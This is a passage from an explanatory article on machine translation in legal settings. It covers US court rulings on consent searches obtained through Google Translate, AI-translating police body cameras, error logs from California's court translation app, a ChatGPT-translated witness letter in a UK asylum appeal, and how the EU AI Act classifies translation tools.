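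Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite those words. Sara Gardner counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he replied "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating a garbled question about his driving licence. Gardner also said that Google Translate could not take context into account. That was already too strong in 2017, because Google had moved Spanish to a neural network the year before, and such a network uses the rest of the sentence as context, although nothing in Wolting's sentence indicated that a police officer was asking.

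Nobody could establish what the screen had shown, because the patrol car's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora's voice and the sound of typing but not Wolting's question or the Spanish translation. Just before the supposed consent, Wolting asked in English whether Cruz-Zamora understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." Judge Murguia ruled that the prosecution had not proved consent, because Cruz-Zamora might have been obeying what he took for an order.

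According to Wolting, however, Cruz-Zamora told him not to steal his money, which he probably wouldn't have said unless he expected Wolting to go into the car. Murguia recounts the remark but does not weigh it in his analysis. The remark doesn't prove consent, because a driver who thought he had no choice could have said the same thing, but it makes it less likely that the wrong verb misled Cruz-Zamora about what Wolting was going to do.

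The prosecution also argued that the good-faith exception applied. Judges exclude evidence from unlawful searches to deter police misconduct, but under this exception they may admit it if the officer's mistake was objectively reasonable. The prosecution said that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not catch a human interpreter's error either. Murguia rejected this argument and excluded the drugs. The appeals court above him had applied the exception to mistakes by neutral outsiders but not to an officer's own factual mistakes. He thought it might be reasonable to use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, though he had not known he could call one.

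### Three other stops

Almost the same Spanish words had led to the opposite result in Texas a year earlier, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) recounts that the trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. The driver opened it. The trooper found nothing, so he used Google Translate to find a Spanish question and twice asked, "¿Puedo buscar?" The driver said yes both times, and the trooper found methamphetamine in the second search. The court considered the translation imprecise but clear enough in context, and added that the trooper had relied on it in good faith.

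In December 2018, Pennsylvania state trooper Jeremy Hoy used Google Translate to ask a driver for consent to a search, although he had Spanish consent forms in his car. Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, notes that the app left many of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned others into nonsense about a bear and a coat. Hoy asked to "see" the luggage. The driver, Carmenates, who was standing in the cold without a jacket, said "sí" and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag, which Carmenates opened. The bags held about 39 pounds of marijuana. Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage and that he did not believe he could refuse.

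The trial judge excluded the marijuana. A panel of three appeal judges disagreed in an opinion by McLaughlin (2020), *Com. v. Carmenates, V. (opinion)*. Their court then withdrew that decision, and nine of its judges reheard the case and upheld the exclusion. They criticised Hoy for not using the forms and for choosing a vague word. The decisive word, "see", is vague in English too, so the app may have translated it correctly.

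In the third case, *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, the conversation was spoken into a translation app on a phone. Ramirez-Mendoza, the driver, tried to explain that her boyfriend drove a truck, and the app produced "My boyfriend is a trailer". Later Corporal Mark Conrad said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" An FBI linguist translated the app's Spanish back into English as a statement that he liked to search the car to make sure it was all right. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded. Conrad searched the car and found a large package of fentanyl.

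Chief Judge Matthew Brann ruled that she had not consented. The prosecution had not called the linguist to testify, so Brann had no verified evidence that the app's verb, *registrar*, meant "to search". If the linguist was right, the app had turned a request into something closer to an order. Brann called the app useful but wrote of its "alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and added, "It need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent." Conrad could have used a consent form or the drug-sniffing dog in the back of his car, but gave no good reason for not doing so.

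Although Brann accepted Ramirez-Mendoza's argument about the app, he denied her motion and admitted the fentanyl because he found that Conrad had probable cause and did not need consent. The car smelled strongly of air freshener, had a single key and belonged to somebody else. Ramirez-Mendoza had two phones, was driving quickly across the country and, most importantly, had shown false identification.

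### More recent rulings, and why the results differ

Two federal appeals courts have upheld searches after police conversations that used a translation app, both in unpublished opinions, which do not bind later courts. In 2024, the Eleventh Circuit considered a stop in Alabama in *United States of America v. Enrique Miranda Martinez*. The officer, Stacey McElroy, had used Google Translate to ask about the driver's travels, but he asked for consent with a Spanish phrase from his police training, "¿Me permite registrar vehiculo?" A court interpreter testified for the defence that a colleague in Cuba, Martinez's home country, said nobody there would understand *registrar* as "search", but he conceded that he himself had no doubt what McElroy was asking. The judges upheld the consent but expressed concern about the verb, which a driver could take as a question about the car's registration. The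 federal drug agency's Spanish consent form uses the same verb, so the ambiguity is not limited to machine translation.

*United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025) upheld a search in Kentucky after trooper Ethan Whitlock asked for consent using typed Google translations and the driver nodded. The driver's lawyers submitted screenshots in which Google translated "search" as a Spanish word for "register", but the court called this a hypothetical concern because there was no evidence of a mistranslation at this stop and the driver had not looked confused. Whitlock had testified that Spanish speakers usually understood the app and were obviously confused when they did not. That is weak evidence, because a driver who misunderstood and nodded would have looked to him like one who understood.

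| Case | How the officer asked | What the driver did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna, Texas | In English with gestures, then "¿Puedo buscar?" | Opened the trunk, then said yes twice | Valid consent |
| Cruz-Zamora, Kansas | Typed question, with no record of the Spanish | Said he did not understand, then "Go. Yes" | No valid consent, drugs excluded |
| Carmenates, Pennsylvania | Through the app, asking to "see" luggage | Said yes and opened the bag the trooper pointed to | No valid consent, drugs excluded |
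| Ramirez-Mendoza, Pennsylvania | Spoken request that probably became a statement | Said "uh-huh" and nodded | No valid consent, drugs admitted on other grounds |
| Martinez, Alabama | Memorised Spanish phrase | Nodded and said "yeah" | Valid consent |
| Ceja-Torres, Kentucky | Typed question | Nodded | Valid consent |

The choice of verb explains little about the rulings. Judges accepted *buscar* in Texas but not in Kansas, and *registrar* in Alabama but not in Pennsylvania. The driver's behaviour explains more, though judges can interpret similar behaviour in opposite ways. Salas Antuna opened the trunk that the trooper was pointing to, and the court took this as a sign that he understood. Carmenates also opened the bag that Hoy was pointing to, but the court in that case took the pointing as a sign that words had failed. Appeal judges also defer to the trial judge's view of the facts,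 and the trial judge had believed the driver in *Carmenates* and the police in *Martinez* and *Ceja-Torres*.

For unnoticed errors, the most important difference is who loses when nobody can reconstruct the translation. Murguia and Brann counted that against the prosecution, which has to prove consent. In *Ceja-Torres*, the lack of evidence of a mistranslation counted against the driver, but a driver has almost no way to show an error if nobody saved the Spanish sentence. The Kansas approach therefore gives police a reason to save the text, while under the Kentucky approach they may be better off not saving it. A certified translation of the whole conversation is much better evidence than an officer's impression of a nod, and Brann mentions a Georgia case in which one supported the driver's consent.

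### Suspicion from translated answers

Murguia would let officers use the app for basic questions, but the answers can also help justify a search. In the Alabama case, a second officer asked Martinez in mixed Spanish and English whether he had been to Las Vegas, and he said no. The officer asked again through Google Translate, and Martinez said he had been there and to Texas. McElroy remarked that his answers were "all over the place". The Eleventh Circuit counted the men's failure to give a straight account of their travel plans among the reasons that justified prolonging the stop.

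Martinez may have been lying, or he may have understood the question only the second time. The officers had other grounds for suspicion, since they had noticed pry marks on a cooler and his passenger said the car was coming from Pensacola when it was heading there. In a case with less evidence, an answer that changed because the translation changed could do the same harm as a false contradiction in an asylum file.

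In *Ramirez-Mendoza*, Brann refused to trust the app for the driver's consent but counted her fast trip from California towards probable cause, although Conrad had learned about it partly through the app. This is defensible, because the driver also said in English that she had been driving for three days, and the false identification did not depend on translation. A defence lawyer will still find suspicion harder to challenge than consent, because it can build up from a dozen answers rather than one exchange, and the app may have slightly changed any of them.

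### Can an officer reasonably trust the app?

*"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, offers a broader argument against the good-faith exception. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that police found after an error in a warrant database led them to arrest a man. Such databases are usually accurate, so an officer can reasonably trust them. But the post argues that everyone knows Google Translate gives only a rough idea of what someone means. An officer who uses it to ask for consent should therefore expect mistranslations, and the exception should not excuse them.

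This argument depends on what people could reasonably believe about the app around the time of the Kansas ruling. Translation systems have improved greatly since then, especially in well-supported languages such as Spanish. An officer who trusts a current system with a short Spanish question has better grounds than Wolting had, and by the post's own reasoning the app is becoming more like the warrant database. A judge could then find that the driver had not consented and still admit the evidence. With better software, fewer drivers would misunderstand the question, but those who did would be less likely to get the evidence excluded.

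Good results in Spanish do not make it reasonable to trust the same app in Pashto, though. Brann also would not infer that the app had translated Conrad's request correctly merely because it generally worked. That position becomes harder to defend as the software improves. The prosecution in his court only had to show that consent was more likely than not, and if tests proved that an app translated such requests correctly 99 times in 100, that alone would be substantial evidence. But Brann had just read a conversation full of bizarre translations, which would be a reason for doubt however accurate the app was on average.

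Both judges gave weight to the alternatives, and a printed consent form remains a good one however much the app improves. A competent translator can check the form once, officers can use it thousands of times, and the signed copy records exactly what the driver read. Brann cites a Tennessee case in which mistakes had made a form nonsensical, but the court could still read what the form said.

In *Herring*, the Supreme Court also said that excluding evidence could be justified if police had been reckless in maintaining their warrant system. By analogy, a department that issued a translation app without checking how well it worked in the languages its officers encounter would have a weak claim to good faith, even if each officer's trust in the app was understandable.

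### The arrest over "good morning"

Police also act on translations of words not addressed to them. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer on Facebook, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them." Israeli police learned of the post, and because attackers had used bulldozers before, the picture seemed to confirm the mistranslation. They arrested him and questioned him for several hours.

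No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest, according to press reports retold on an interpreter's blog in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026). Police released the man once they discovered the mistake. Unlike the Spanish on Wolting's screen, the man's own words were still available, and anyone who knew Arabic could have checked them in seconds. This probably helped to clear him quickly after the arrest.

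Searching translated posts for threats is risky even with very accurate software, because real threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one post in 100,000 is a threat. If the software translates every threat correctly but also turns one harmless post in 100,000 into a threat, about half of the apparent threats police find will be false. Police therefore still need to read the original post, even when the software's error rate is low.

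### Body cameras that translate

In 2026, several American police departments began using body cameras with a built-in translator made by Axon, a large supplier of police equipment. Stockton was one of the first major cities in California to do so, according to CBS News' *Stockton police roll out AI-powered body cameras that translate over 50 languages*. The department gave the cameras to more than 300 officers, according to InternetUA's *У США поліцейські отримали бодікамери зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the CBS report. Almost half of Stockton's residents speak a language other than English at home, and the police chief, Stanley McFadden, said the cameras would help officers get information that could save a life.

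Other departments later added AI translation to their body-worn cameras. The sheriff's office in Howard County, Maryland, had it by July, according to WCBM's *Howard County Sheriff's Office adds AI translation technology to body-worn cameras* (2026). The Delaware State Police launched it in November with more than 50 languages, Peters (2026) reported in *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*. Cost has kept other departments in Delaware from using it, Sanchez (2026) reported in *State troopers use AI translation tech, costs prohibit other departments’ use*.

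In 6abc's *Philadelphia police adopt real-time body camera translation ahead of FIFA World Cup* (2026), police demonstrated how the cameras translate. An officer presses a button twice, and an AI assistant listens and translates aloud in both directions. Sergeant Pat Delaney said the camera does this "almost instantly". Previously, the officer had to call the department's operations room, which connected the call to an outside translation service. Officers therefore already had help, presumably from human interpreters, and machine translation replaces it with a faster service. Such tools may also make language lessons seem less necessary, and ICE has already dropped Spanish training for its recruits.

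In one demonstration, a parent reported that their 12-year-old daughter had not come home. When a child is missing, a rough translation now is clearly better than a good one in ten minutes, and the officer can confirm the details later. An officer can use the camera just as easily to ask to search a car, though that request is seldom as urgent.

Early reports of police use describe conversations that went well. Gunn (2026), in *Colorado police officer uses body cam to communicate in Mandarin*, covered one traffic stop, and KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) described another, in Washington state, as "a rather normal encounter". A smooth conversation benefits the driver, but it is poor evidence of accuracy because it can happen despite mistranslations.

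The departments advertise how many languages the camera translates, but that number doesn't measure accuracy. In KIRO 7's *Renton police debut bodycam that translates over 50 languages in real-time* (2026), police in Renton, Washington, promised "no waiting, no confusion, no unnecessary tension" from a camera that Axon says translates 56 languages. Neither that report nor 6abc's gives an error rate for any language or mentions limits on what officers may use the camera for. Murguia's distinction would make a workable limit, under which officers could use the camera for emergencies and basic questions, and a printed form for consent.

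The cameras could fix the problem that decided the Kansas case. If an officer records the stop and the department keeps the footage, an interpreter can later listen to both the driver's words and the spoken translation. But Renton police say the camera also transcribes every conversation so that officers can write reports faster. If an officer copies the English version of an answer into a report, any mistranslation becomes the official account of what the driver said, and few people will replay the recording unless somebody contests the case.

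## Courts and tribunals: machine-translated hearings and evidence

Courts ought to be better than roadside officers at catching mistranslations. They schedule hearings in advance, which leaves time to book an interpreter, and each side benefits from finding mistakes in the other's evidence. How much this helps depends on how people use the software. A party who misunderstands a question in an app-translated hearing has to answer it on the spot. If a letter offered as evidence was machine-translated, the other side can compare the English with the original, provided it has the original and thinks to check. Lawyers and investigators may also use machine translation before trial to sift through foreign-language material, and an error at that stage can keep a document from reaching the court.

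### An arrest at San Francisco's immigration court

On October 2, 2025, a young Chinese man who appeared to speak no English attended a hearing at San Francisco's immigration court. His lawyer, Sidi Gu, appeared by video. When Judge Patrick O'Brien asked, the government's lawyer said he wanted to dismiss the case, a sign that ICE agents would try to arrest the man afterwards. According to Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, O'Brien then explained the coming arrest to the man through a "virtual interpreter". Three agents met him as he left the courtroom, one of whom seemed to speak fluent Mandarin.

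Respond Crisis Translation's *Unlawful arrest of Chinese asylum seeker forced to rely on Google Translate* cites the Mission Local article but states that O'Brien used machine translation because there was no interpreter. The article doesn't support this, and its reporter described Gu as appearing "virtually", so the interpreter was probably a person on a remote connection.

Google Translate did play a smaller part. The volunteer lawyers at the court spoke no Mandarin, and a court observer who offered to help spoke only "a little". She and one of the lawyers, Eva Landeros, used the app to collect the man's emergency contact and the details for a habeas corpus petition, which challenges the legality of an arrest. A mistake in a name or phone number could have done harm, but he could have written those down himself. The volunteers had only minutes before the agents took him away, and without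 the app they might have collected nothing.

ICE agents had used their own translation app during another arrest at the court that spring. Amanda Maya, a volunteer lawyer, told Mission Local (2025) that she was walking a Chinese immigrant to the elevator when three agents grabbed him. She objected that he spoke no English, so they showed him his rights on a phone. Maya saw no sign that he could read the screen, or read at all, and had no way to ask him, so even an accurate translation may not have told him his rights.

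### California's app for clerks and self-help centres

Spulak (2025) advises courts never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions. Spulak wrote this guidance, *Machine Translation*, for the National Center for State Courts, an American non-profit that advises courts. Outside the courtroom, staff may use machine translation for brief, simple exchanges, such as directions to the bathroom. Spulak warns that even directions can have legal consequences, because someone sent to the wrong courtroom may miss a hearing.

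Spulak supports this caution partly with a 2021 study of emergency department instructions that found Google Translate 94 percent accurate for Spanish, 68 percent for Farsi and 55 percent for Armenian. Those figures are too old to justify a permanent ban. A better reason for caution is that court staff often can't tell what has gone wrong. Spulak describes a pilot project in which the software kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. The public was confused, and the staff couldn't see why because they didn't speak the language.

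In July 2021, California's courts launched a translation app for conversations at clerks' windows, self-help centres and information desks, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). The app covered more than 130 languages and was available to 28 courts. It used a customised Google model for Spanish and Google Translate for all other languages. Staff were supposed to use it only when they had no other language help, and not for complex legal questions.

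Legal aid groups later obtained logs of the conversations through public records requests and had human translators check some of them. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026) gives examples.

| What the speaker meant | What the app produced |
|---|---|
| "I have a DUI" (a drunk-driving offence) | "I have an IUD" (a contraceptive device) |
| "I do not have so much money" (in Punjabi) | "I have so much money" |
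| A plea of "no contest" | Spanish for "there is no competition" |
| Fear that another person might hurt the speaker | "I'll be scared If you do something to me" |
| Probably "asking the judge to reduce the fee" | Spanish for stinging the judge to bring down the fever |

The first error came from speech recognition. The speaker used the English letters "DUI" in a Spanish sentence, and the app transcribed them as "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD, then translated that abbreviation correctly. In the last example, the app produced a nonsensical transcript of a staff member explaining a form to someone facing a $700 fine, then translated the transcript accurately.

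A clerk could see that an IUD had nothing to do with a court file. The Punjabi error could ruin a request to lower a fine, and it was harder to spot because "I have so much money" is an ordinary sentence. In another exchange, the app turned a visitor's words into "Honda navi" and "Not alive handanovic", probably because it was set to the wrong language. The clerk noticed the failure but blamed the visitor, replying "Because you don't make sense" and then "We're done."

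The groups chose these examples to criticise the app, so the examples don't show how often it failed, and neither do the staff's opinions. In one survey, 18 responses from courts rated the app's quality and accuracy at about 7 on average, and the highest rating was 10. One of the 10s came from a clerks' office that had not used the app yet. Another court, San Benito, reserved the app for emergencies in the courtroom, although its designers had meant it only for use outside the courtroom.

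The Judicial Council reported that an expert reviewed all Spanish conversations to help improve the app, but California Rural Legal Assistance says reviewers saw only some of them. Neither describes a review of conversations in other languages, so the Punjabi mistake could have gone unnoticed if the legal aid groups had not asked for the logs. Even a review of every conversation would usually have come too late to help the person at the window.

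The courts stopped using the app in April 2026. The groups now want a qualified person to review any machine translation before it reaches the public. This is practical for documents, but in a live conversation the reviewer would have to be present and could interpret instead. The demand therefore amounts to a ban on live machine translation, and that ban would be hard to enforce. One family law office in California gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence the English forms for a restraining order and told her to complete them with Google Translate. If free apps replace the official one, the courts will probably lose the logs that made its errors visible.

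Before that, even court administrators may not have known about all the machine translation in courts. When Spulak's organisation surveyed state officials responsible for language services, only one of the eleven who answered reported any, and that was automatic captioning in English. California's app was in use at the time, so either California didn't answer or its answer left the app out.

The court in Orange County, also in California, customised a commercial translation product for legal terms in Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators and interpreters to check the results. The State Justice Institute, which funds court projects, credits this combination with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases. The method suits written translations because they can wait for a reviewer.

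### The ChatGPT letter in *AA v SOSHD*

Someone could have checked the witness's letter in *AA v SOSHD*, the UK asylum appeal of October 2026. The witness, whom the tribunal called YR, said he and the appellant had been politically active together in Egypt. His letter certified that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood and described him as one of its distinguished members. It had no statement of truth, the signed declaration that normally appears on a witness statement.

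YR credited the translation to his daughter until Judge CJ Williams noticed a stray chatbot sentence in it. YR then said that she had only compared ChatGPT's English with his Arabic. The judge thought the appellant's solicitors should have caught the sentence.

Lee reports that the Home Office did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT, given that a person had also been involved. It argued that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his activities. But translation can create such a difference. If YR's Arabic said only that the appellant was an active or respected member, "distinguished" would overstate what YR wrote. The tribunal would need the Arabic text to check.

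A chatbot can also change a letter in ways that a conventional translation app usually doesn't. ChatGPT ended by offering a version with "more neutral wording", which shows that it would rewrite the letter as well as translate it. The daughter's comparison is some protection against this, and YR was in front of the judge to answer questions. But the daughter was the witness's relative, and she may not have known which small changes matter in an asylum appeal.

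If YR had deleted the last sentence, there would have been little reason to doubt his first answer, since good English was consistent with his daughter having translated the letter. In Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, a barrister doubts that people or software can reliably identify AI use in legal documents without an admission, an audit trail or an obvious sign. The judge could have asked YR directly how he made the translation, or asked to see his chat history, but neither would have shown whether the translation was right. To establish that, a competent person would have to compare it with the Arabic, and this check works equally well whether ChatGPT or the daughter translated the letter.

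The same article describes *Godwin v Godwin*, a 2026 English case about what should happen to a dead person's body. Two witnesses had run their English statements through ChatGPT, they said only for grammar, spelling and presentation. The judge did not have their first drafts, could not be sure that the final words were their own, and treated their evidence with caution. The judge also saw no good reason for them to use ChatGPT. A witness who writes in Arabic has a good reason, because he needs a translation, but the court needs his first draft just as much.

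In England's civil courts, a witness must normally make a statement in their own language, and the party relying on it must file the original with a translation that the translator has certified. Errors in a machine translation might still not be visible from the translation alone, but the other side would have the original and could check any sentence that mattered.

### What a translator's certificate proves

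In US immigration courts, the translator of a document must certify that she is competent to translate it and that the translation is true and accurate to the best of her abilities. She doesn't have to hold a licence, pass an examination or disclose how she made the translation.

A bilingual person who runs a birth certificate through DeepL, checks every line and corrects the mistakes can honestly sign a translator's certificate, and the result may be better than if she had translated it without the software. But an applicant's friend who knows no Pashto can paste a Pashto letter into the same program and sign the same statement. His certificate would be false, because he isn't competent to translate the letter, yet it would look just like hers. Software can't take responsibility for a translation, so the certificate is useful mainly because it names a person the court can question. A judge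 who wants to know whether anyone checked the machine's work has to ask that person.

The immigration courts have a better safeguard when an applicant who doesn't understand English signs a declaration in English. A competent interpreter must certify that someone has read it to her in a language she understands, and that she understood it before signing. She can then correct an "I" that has become "we", because she knows what happened. This works only if the interpreter translates the whole English version for her himself. If he summarises it or plays it through an app, the error may disappear on the way back into her language.

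A certified translation can also expose human mistakes. A judge had relied on a contradiction between a man's asylum interview and his witness statement. On appeal to the UK's Upper Tribunal, the man argued that the interview transcript wrongly had him saying "Ministry of Information", and that his interpreter, not he, had said "Ministry of International Security". He could make this argument because he had a certified translation to compare with the transcript.

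In a criminal trial, the accused may also want to cross-examine whoever translated her words. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), a border officer told the jury what the defendant had said, relying on a telephone interpreter's translation. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the defendant had a right to confront the interpreter, but upheld her conviction. Other appeals courts often treat a competent interpreter as a mere channel and the English words as the speaker's own.

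A translation app fits neither view well. The defence can't cross-examine it, and a judge who treats it as a channel needs reason to believe it is accurate in the language concerned. In 2015 another appeals court ruled that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The court added that a party might still have to show that the program was reliable. If judges apply this reasoning to translation, the parties will argue about test results and the original recording. A draft federal evidence rule, published for comment in August 2025, would similarly require a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses.

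### Should parties have to disclose machine translation?

Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in October 2025 encourages them to ask questions much like Judge Williams's. If someone without a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot for a document, the judge may ask about it and about any checks for accuracy. Lawyers who use AI responsibly don't usually need to mention it, and the questioning works only when the judge already suspects that AI was used.

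The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, considers firmer rules for lawyers but would exempt "administrative" uses such as spelling correction and transcription. The exemption is odd for transcription, because California's app made its error in the drunk-driving case at that stage, before translation began.

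The Council asked whether a translator's signed statement of accuracy should be enough. It also suggested allowing publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool. Where necessary, the rules would also have to confirm that opponents may use such a tool to check the result. An alternative proposal would allow only lawyers to use machine translation this way, and they would have to name the tool.

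If a party names the tool it used, its opponent learns that the translation may need checking. The tribunal did not know even that when it received YR's letter. But running the same tool again is a weak check, because it will often repeat the mistake. A different tool may catch the error, but both may be poor at the same language. The opponent may also be unable to reproduce the translation months later, after the provider has changed the model. An opponent who has the original text and a bilingual colleague can check the translation without knowing which tool produced it.

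In a mid-2026 update, the Council's working group saw no need for new AI rules on pleadings and legal arguments, but had not decided about witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026) reported that the group was considering whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were already sufficient, and expected to finish its report later that year. Cross-examination can reveal a mistranslation if the witness hears the disputed sentence in her own language and explains what she wrote, but it can also make her seem to be changing her story.

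Courts elsewhere disagree about disclosure. The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires affidavits and witness statements to declare that AI did not generate their content, but it is unclear whether translating a statement counts as generating it. Singapore permits AI in court documents, but a court may ask the user to declare that they followed its guidance. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must say so on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania asks parties to name the tool they used, identify the passages they used it for, and certify that all citations are accurate. Rules like the last two respond mainly to invented case citations. A lawyer could comply with them fully and still file a translated letter that wrongly calls a cousin a brother.

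The Upper Tribunal has said that uploading confidential documents to a public chatbot such as ChatGPT gives up client confidentiality and legal privilege, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*. A solicitor who translates a client's statement this way may therefore harm the client even if the translation is flawless, and may be reluctant to disclose doing so.

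### Sifting messages before trial

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators seize phones containing 50,000 messages in Mandarin, 100 of which matter to the case. They translate everything by machine, search the English for suspicious words and send the 500 most promising messages to a human translator. She will probably correct the errors in those 500. But if the search misses five of the important messages because the software mistranslated a slang word for money, she will never see them.

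Messages hidden by mistranslation may help the accused. American prosecutors have to give the defence any important evidence that favours the defendant, but they can't recognise an alibi that the software has mistranslated as small talk. The defence may receive a copy of the whole phone but search it with the same software, and so miss the alibi too.

Machine translation is still easier to justify here than in a hearing, because a single translator could not read most of the 50,000 messages in a reasonable time, and a person checks the ones that end up as evidence. Checking a random sample of the rejected messages would catch a system that fails often but probably miss rare errors. If five of 49,500 rejected messages are important, a sample of 300 has only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Investigators would do better to ask a Mandarin speaker for search terms, including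 slang, and run them on the original messages.

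## How rules decide whether translation counts as a high-risk use

Governments also have general rules for AI, most of which begin by sorting uses into riskier and less risky ones. Riskier uses get testing, supervision and usually some way to complain, while other uses get very little. The most important decision about overseeing machine translation is therefore which group a use belongs in, and somebody makes that decision before the software translates anything.

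European Union rules do mention translation, mainly as an example of a use that needs no special oversight. The fourth premise, that formal rules often leave translation out, therefore needs correcting for the EU.

### The EU's list and its exemption

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems by use, in eight areas. The list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa or residence applications, systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law.

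High-risk systems remain legal, but the label gives much more protection to the person whose words are translated. The provider, which is the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must state how accurate it is and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. An authority that uses the system to help make a decision about someone must tell that person.

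Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*). Unless it profiles people, a system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

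The European Union's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "AI systems used for translation of initial documents" among its examples of preparatory tasks, which it describes as having a very low possible impact on the later assessment. It doesn't define an initial document. A birth certificate is probably one, and a bad translation of it will usually do little harm. But the first batch of papers may also include a letter in which a militia threatens to kill the applicant, and her whole claim may rest on that letter.

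### What the Commission's draft does with translation

The Act required the European Commission to explain these rules, with examples, by February 2, 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on May 19. Under the draft, providers must read the exemptions narrowly. A preparatory task comes before the actual assessment, and its output may inform an official's assessment only as a general input, such as supplementary information. The draft's example is a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case.

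The Commission's draft lists translating interview transcripts among its examples of exempt preparatory tasks, beside transcription and neutral summaries. This goes well beyond the "initial documents" of recital 53. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own definition, because a translated asylum interview is hardly supplementary information when it is most of the evidence for an applicant who has no documents.

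Other uses of translation don't need an exemption because they aren't on the high-risk list. The Commission considers that police who translate or transcribe material are working with evidence rather than evaluating its reliability. Software that transcribes court hearings isn't listed either. The Commission acknowledges that errors in such a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but holds that this doesn't change the system's purpose. The same reasoning would probably apply to translation in court, though the Commission gives no example of it.

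| Use | Treatment under the draft | Must the provider register the system? |
|---|---|---|
| An asylum office translates interview transcripts | On the list, but exempt as a preparatory task | Yes |
| An asylum office uses one assistant that translates statements and flags contradictions | High-risk | Yes, and all the other duties apply |
| Police translate seized messages | Outside the list | No |
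| A court transcribes a hearing | Outside the list | No |
| A lawyer or witness translates evidence | Outside the list | No |
| An officer opens a general translation app | Probably outside the list | Probably not |

The last row follows from how the Act defines a use, which depends on the purpose for which the provider offers the system. Google offers its translation app to anyone for any purpose. An authority can itself become the provider if it gives a general system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. But if translation is exempt even in software designed for asylum offices, an asylum office that adopts a general app for translation won't trigger that rule.

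The draft would exempt a system that produced a disputed translation, yet a system that helps officials examine the resulting complaint may be high-risk. This odd result arises because the Commission counts complaints about interpretation among those that can affect the fairness of an asylum decision.

### The draft tried on one interview

If the Pashto speaker whose "I" became "we" sought asylum in the EU, she would have a human interpreter at her interview, as EU law requires. The asylum office might also record the interview and use software to translate the Pashto transcript for her file. Under the draft, that translation would count as a preparatory task.

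The Commission adds that a system loses the exemption if it goes further, for instance by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". The companions implied by "we" are such an element. But the software probably wouldn't lose its exemption over this mistranslation, because classification depends on what the provider intended the system to do, and providers don't intend their systems to add people to an applicant's account. If every addition counted regardless of intent, almost no translation system would be exempt, since even choosing "he" or "she" for a Persian pronoun adds something the speaker didn't specify. So the condition seems to restrict features, such as a function that fills gaps in an applicant's account, but not errors.

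Another rule in the draft looks more useful. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences an individual decision. A component that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption. This is meant to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts.

Suppose the office also has a tool that marks differences in wording between an applicant's current and earlier statements. The Commission considers this tool exempt too, provided that it marks only verbatim differences and doesn't judge whether they matter. Together, the two exempt tools would turn a mistranslated pronoun into a highlighted change in her story. If the office runs them as one system, the combination should be high-risk. (Even accurate translations would give the highlighter trouble, since two good translations of a sentence seldom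 use exactly the same words.)

Without the highlighter, the officer compares the two English statements himself and notices the "we". The mistranslation influences his decision just as much, but the translation software is now the only AI involved, and it stays exempt. The result depends on whether software or a person compares the statements, which has little to do with how much the decision relies on the translation.

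This is reasonable, because if every tool whose errors might affect a decision were high-risk, the label would cover the software that turns a scanned visa file into searchable text, which can misread a date. But a caseworker who doubts the date can look at the scan, while he can't check a doubtful translation against the original because he can't read Pashto.

### Who decides, and who can find out

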